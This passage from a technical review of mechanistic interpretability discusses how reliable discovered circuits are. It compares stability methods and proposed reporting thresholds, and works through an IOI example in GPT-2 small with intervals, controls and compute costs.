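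Voting can also hide a difference between templates. Suppose 50 prompts use one template and 50 use another, and an edge has an effect of 1 on the first template and 0 on the second. The search keeps edges with an average effect above 0.3. If each draw contains about 40 prompts, the edge's average stays near 0.5, so it enters almost every circuit and the procedure certifies it. If each draw contains only one prompt, the edge enters about half of the circuits and the procedure abstains. The model is the same in both cases, and neither result shows that the edge matters for only one template.

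The table shows which sources of variation each method addresses.

| Source of variation | CEAP | Bootstrap edge selection | Certified Circuits | CIRCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sample of prompts | Reduces noise in the scores | Favours edges with consistent scores | Limits the effect of a few edits | Not addressed |
| Pruning threshold | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Keeps edges that survive the thresholds tried |
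| Different templates | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Ablation, corrupted prompts or metric | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Retrained model | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Extending the voting to the other rows would combine answers to different questions, and the result may not answer any of them. In the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied, the edge that carries the characters' positions is necessary to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. A consensus across the two ablations would drop that edge, so the resulting circuit would fail under zero ablation even if it were stable.

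## What to report with a circuit score, and how to read one without error bars

None of these methods deals with every source of instability, so researchers still have to report how much remains. Méloux and colleagues and Mahale each propose a rule for circuits, and Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M1 — Reliability* sets numerical limits. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* describes a three-stage test, Predict–Intervene–Validate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend a general protocol in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research for AI safety.

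| Proposal | What researchers should do | Pass mark | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples | Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 | Offered as tentative |
| Mechanistic Validity | Score the circuit on 100 subsamples and with at least three seeds | 95% interval no wider than 0.05, standard deviation between seeds at most 0.02 | Called "reasonable", not derived |
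| Mahale | Repeat the search with every defensible setting | At least 80%, 90% or 95% of settings give the same statement | Fixed before the study, not derived |
| Bugaud | Make a blind prediction, intervene, then test in new conditions | Each study sets its own in advance | Power analysis for the sample sizes |
| Barez and colleagues | Measure five qualities, including stability | None | – |

The fixed pass marks in this table are all conventions. They can be useful, but only to readers who know what can pass them.

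### What the pass marks allow

If two circuits of equal size have a Jaccard index of J, they share 2J / (1 + J) of their edges, so an index of 0.8 means that about 89% of the edges are the same. Small circuits have difficulty reaching 0.8, since two 7-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of only 6/8, or 0.75. Very large circuits reach it easily, and even random ones have an index of about 0.8 if each contains 89% of the model's edges.

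Méloux and colleagues measured an average index of 0.561 in their own bootstrap tests, well below the 0.8 threshold. They ask researchers whose circuits fall short to report the result with a caveat rather than withhold it. To justify a threshold of 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9, someone would have to show that circuits scoring above 0.8 do better at something else, such as working on new templates.

The Mechanistic Validity limits differ between pages. *Measurement Validity* accepts either an interval of up to 0.10 or a reliability of at least 0.7. Its interval limit may be as strict in practice as the one in *Criterion M1*, which uses subsamples of 80% of the prompts and so produces intervals about half as wide as they should be. The stated reason for the 0.7 is that a less reliable measurement contains more noise than signal, but by the page's own formula this is true only below 0.5.

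Scores from only a few seeds can easily fall within the limit on variation between seeds by luck. If the true standard deviation is 0.04, twice the limit, and the scores are normally distributed, three seeds will give an estimate of 0.02 or less about 22% of the time, and ten seeds will do so about 1% of the time.

Mahale's "filability" rule is for statements that a company files with a regulator. It has five steps:

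1. List the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the program that turns a circuit into a statement. It has to be deterministic and can't be a language model.
3. Calculate the share of settings that produce the most common statement, and the flip rate.
4. Accept the statement if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance.
5. Report both figures, the share of settings that gave no circuit, and a breakdown of any pooled result.

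A regulator who uses this rule doesn't have to decide which setting is correct, but someone still has to choose α. The loosest value that Mahale considers, 0.20, allows a lot of disagreement. If 80% of settings produce the same statement, two analysts who pick settings at random would file different statements 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how often their minority statements match. With an α of 0.05, they would differ about 10% of the time.

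The company also chooses the settings, so it could raise the share by including many nearly identical ones. A vague statement passes more easily too, although in Mahale's study even a statement with only two possible versions reached just 73%. The rule should also require the company to file the most common statement, which step 4 does not do as written.

Barez and colleagues set no pass marks and warn that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. One of their measures of stability is the gap between the highest and lowest scores across settings, divided by the average score. The gap tends to grow as more settings are tested, so more thorough studies look less stable. If scores have an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the measure would be about 0.14 with five settings and 0.26 with fifty. The standard deviation is therefore a better figure to report.

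Bugaud has each study commit to its own thresholds before it collects the test data, instead of setting the same ones for every study. In tests on Elman networks, an early and simple type of recurrent network, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their thresholds, so the procedure can reject claims. However, the prediction stage used 300 new networks, and few teams could train that many language models.

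A limit on an interval's width is justified when it follows from a decision. Suppose a team will use a circuit only if its score is at least 0.80, and they expect a score of 0.87. They need an interval of ±0.07 or narrower. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a formula for the number of prompts this takes, which holds for any score that lies between 0 and 1 on each prompt:

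n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the half-width of the interval and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, an interval of ±0.07 requires n = 377 prompts, and one of ±0.025 requires 2,952.

The formula assumes the worst possible variation between prompts and requires the researcher to fix n in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs a different kind of interval. Asiaee tested two intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. The cruder one required 1,875 prompts to show that a 13-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small recovered at least 90% of the model's behaviour, while the one that adapts to the measured variation required 102.

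### What researchers report now

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how networks learn certain mathematical operations. A third paper found that both explanations were partly right, but that they had been impossible to compare because the experiments differed.

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They argue that practical success is not proof enough, because someone still has to define and measure success. To avoid stifling new methods, they want the guidelines to cover only minimum requirements. One precedent they cite is MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce a gene-expression experiment.

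For now, a reporting list like this one suits circuits better than a passing score. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether an interpretation leaves something out, includes more than it needs or holds beyond the cases tested. Readers can apply their own standard if a paper reports the interval, settings and controls.

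Many studies would not meet a minimal reporting list. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research and checks the results. Over 90% of the 30 projects they checked had at least one reproducibility failure. When they checked whether the conclusions were consistent with the evidence, the most common failure was missing statistical significance.

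AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and people wrote the other ten, so these are not failure rates for published papers. A project also counted as failing if it missed a single item in any of three runs, and one item was about repetitive code.

One AI-written study of a circuit for acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between logits, but a rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the write-up didn't mention. If each example contributed one pair of values, the 95% interval for 0.66 would have run from about 0.31 to 0.85, wide enough for readers to see that they shouldn't rely on the number.

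Human evaluators took an average of 2.2 hours to check each project, and often more than three hours for the human-written ones.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team studies IOI in GPT-2 small, using 20 templates with 100 prompt pairs each. They search for a circuit on ten templates and score it on the other ten. Their method is EAP-IG with five steps, averaged over the prompts. They keep 200 edges and replace activations outside the circuit with those from prompts in which one name is different.

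| What they report | Result |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness on the ten new templates | 0.84 |
| 95% interval, resampling prompts | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| 95% interval, resampling whole templates | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Average absolute gap between the circuit's and the model's logit difference | 0.9 (the model's logit difference averages 3.5) |
| 100 bootstrap searches | 140 edges in every circuit, 120 others in about half, mean Jaccard index 0.74 |
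| Faithfulness of the 140 constant edges alone | 0.79 |
| Six combinations of attribution method and aggregation, same ablation | Faithfulness 0.76 to 0.85, most edges in the late layers in all six |
| The same six combinations with three kinds of ablation | Most edges in the late layers in 13 of 18 |
| New searches in five retrained copies of the model | Faithfulness 0.79 to 0.88, standard deviation 0.034 |
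| 100 random circuits of 200 edges | Highest faithfulness 0.11 |
| A 200-edge circuit for Greater-Than, run on IOI | Faithfulness 0.15 |
| A method that examines only the weights | Picks 25 heads for IOI, including 15 of the circuit's 30, and 25 for Greater-Than, including 6 of the 30 |

For a claim about new wordings, the right interval is 0.78 to 0.90, which may still be slightly too narrow because it is based on only ten templates.

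On average, two bootstrap circuits share 170 of their 200 edges, including the 140 that appear in every bootstrap circuit. Their overlap is 170/230, or 0.74, which is below 0.8, so the circuit needs a caveat even though 70% of its edges never change.

Most edges are in the late layers in 72% of all settings, so this claim fails Mahale's rule at every tolerance. But it holds in all six combinations that use the original ablation, so the team can report it if they name the ablation.

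None of the 100 random circuits matches the real one, so p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The weight-based method adds independent support, because two random sets of 25 and 30 heads would share only about five, and the heads it finds for Greater-Than overlap hardly more than that. The retrained copies show that a search can find circuits with similar scores in other models of this kind, but they don't show that those circuits work the same way.

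The results support this sentence:

> A 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small recovers 84% of the model's preference for the right name on new templates (95% interval 78% to 90%) when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from prompts in which one name is different. The same 140 edges appear in every resample, but the choice of the other 60 is uncertain.

They don't support the shorter claim that GPT-2 small does IOI with this circuit. To support that claim, the team would also have to test what the circuit's parts do, for instance by swapping the signal that indicates which name is repeated.

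### What it costs, and what to drop first

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, EAP-IG with five steps takes about 17 forward passes per prompt pair, or 17,000 for one search. The team's other two attribution methods take fewer passes per pair, about 4 for EAP and about 6 for a version that uses gradients only at the two end points.

| Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Searches with three attribution methods and three ablations | 81,000 |
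| Scoring the main circuit, its constant edges and the 17 other versions | 21,000 |
| Scoring 100 bootstrap circuits | 100,000 |
| Scoring 100 random circuits | 100,000 |
| Finding the Greater-Than circuit and running it on IOI | 18,000 |
| Searching and scoring in five retrained copies | 100,000 |
| Total | 420,000 |

The total is about 25 times as many runs as a single search needs, but less than 1% of the 65 million needed for exact patching of every edge on 1,000 prompts. The bootstrap searches need no extra runs because the team stores each edge's score on every prompt.

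The team can drop the retrained copies first, especially if they would have to train them. The claim then applies only to GPT-2 small, which may be all they need. Next, they can leave out the Greater-Than circuit and keep only one ablation, naming it in the claim. They can also score 20 bootstrap circuits instead of 100, and test 20 random circuits on 200 prompts each, because the gap between 0.84 and 0.11 is too large to miss. These cuts bring the total down to 60,000 passes, about three and a half times what one search takes.

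The team should always keep the separate prompts for scoring, the interval, the edge frequencies and one control circuit of equal size. For a first publication, Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* requires only ablation tests and a baseline, and leaves reliability until later. Delaying the interval makes little sense, because it requires no further runs of the model.

With ACDC, each bootstrap search takes as much compute as the original. A team without enough compute for many searches could split the prompts in half and run ACDC on each half, which would give a rough idea of how much the resulting circuits overlap.

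### Reading a score without error bars

If a paper reports that a circuit recovers 87% of a model's logit difference and gives no interval, a reader can conclude that the circuit recovered that much on the prompts tested, with the settings used. Whether the score would be similar on other prompts depends partly on how many were tested. In the earlier IOI example, the interval would be about ±8 percentage points with 50 prompts and about ±0.2 with 100,000.

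An interval over prompts would add little to a score based on 100,000 prompts, the number Wang and colleagues used to measure the full model. The choice of ablation matters much more for their 87% score, since Miller and colleagues got a median well over 100% for the same circuit by ablating edges instead of heads. A reader should look for the number of prompts, the number of templates and the ablation before worrying about a missing interval.

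Without intervals, a reader can't rank two circuits with similar scores. Suppose one circuit scores 87% and another 84%, each on a different set of 100 prompts, and each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. The difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 4, so its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 11. Testing both circuits on the same prompts could give a much narrower interval, but the reader would need the results for each prompt to calculate it.

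Even a narrow interval may not help readers choose between circuits. Asiaee tested IOI circuits with 3 to 13 heads, and all recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's behaviour. The 3-head circuit scored slightly higher than the 7-head one. With 2,000 prompts, the better kind of interval was about ±0.5 points, but Asiaee acknowledges that these intervals don't show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

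A score without error bars also can't support a claim about the task in general. If all the prompts came from a few templates, the circuit might do much worse on other templates, and the reader can't estimate how much worse.

Some claims don't need a formal interval, because the effect is too large for chance to explain. When Merullo and colleagues intervened on a few heads in GPT-2 medium, the model's accuracy on Colored Objects rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Even with only 100 prompts, that gain would be about eight standard errors. Independent evidence can also make up for a missing interval. If patching shows that a head matters for copying names, and its weights show that it raises the logit of whichever name it attends to, the patching result is unlikely to be due to chance.

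This argument works well for claims that a component matters, but less well for claims about exactly how much it matters or which of two circuits is better. A large effect also still needs a control. Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect IIA from models that had learned nothing, and error bars would not have revealed the problem.
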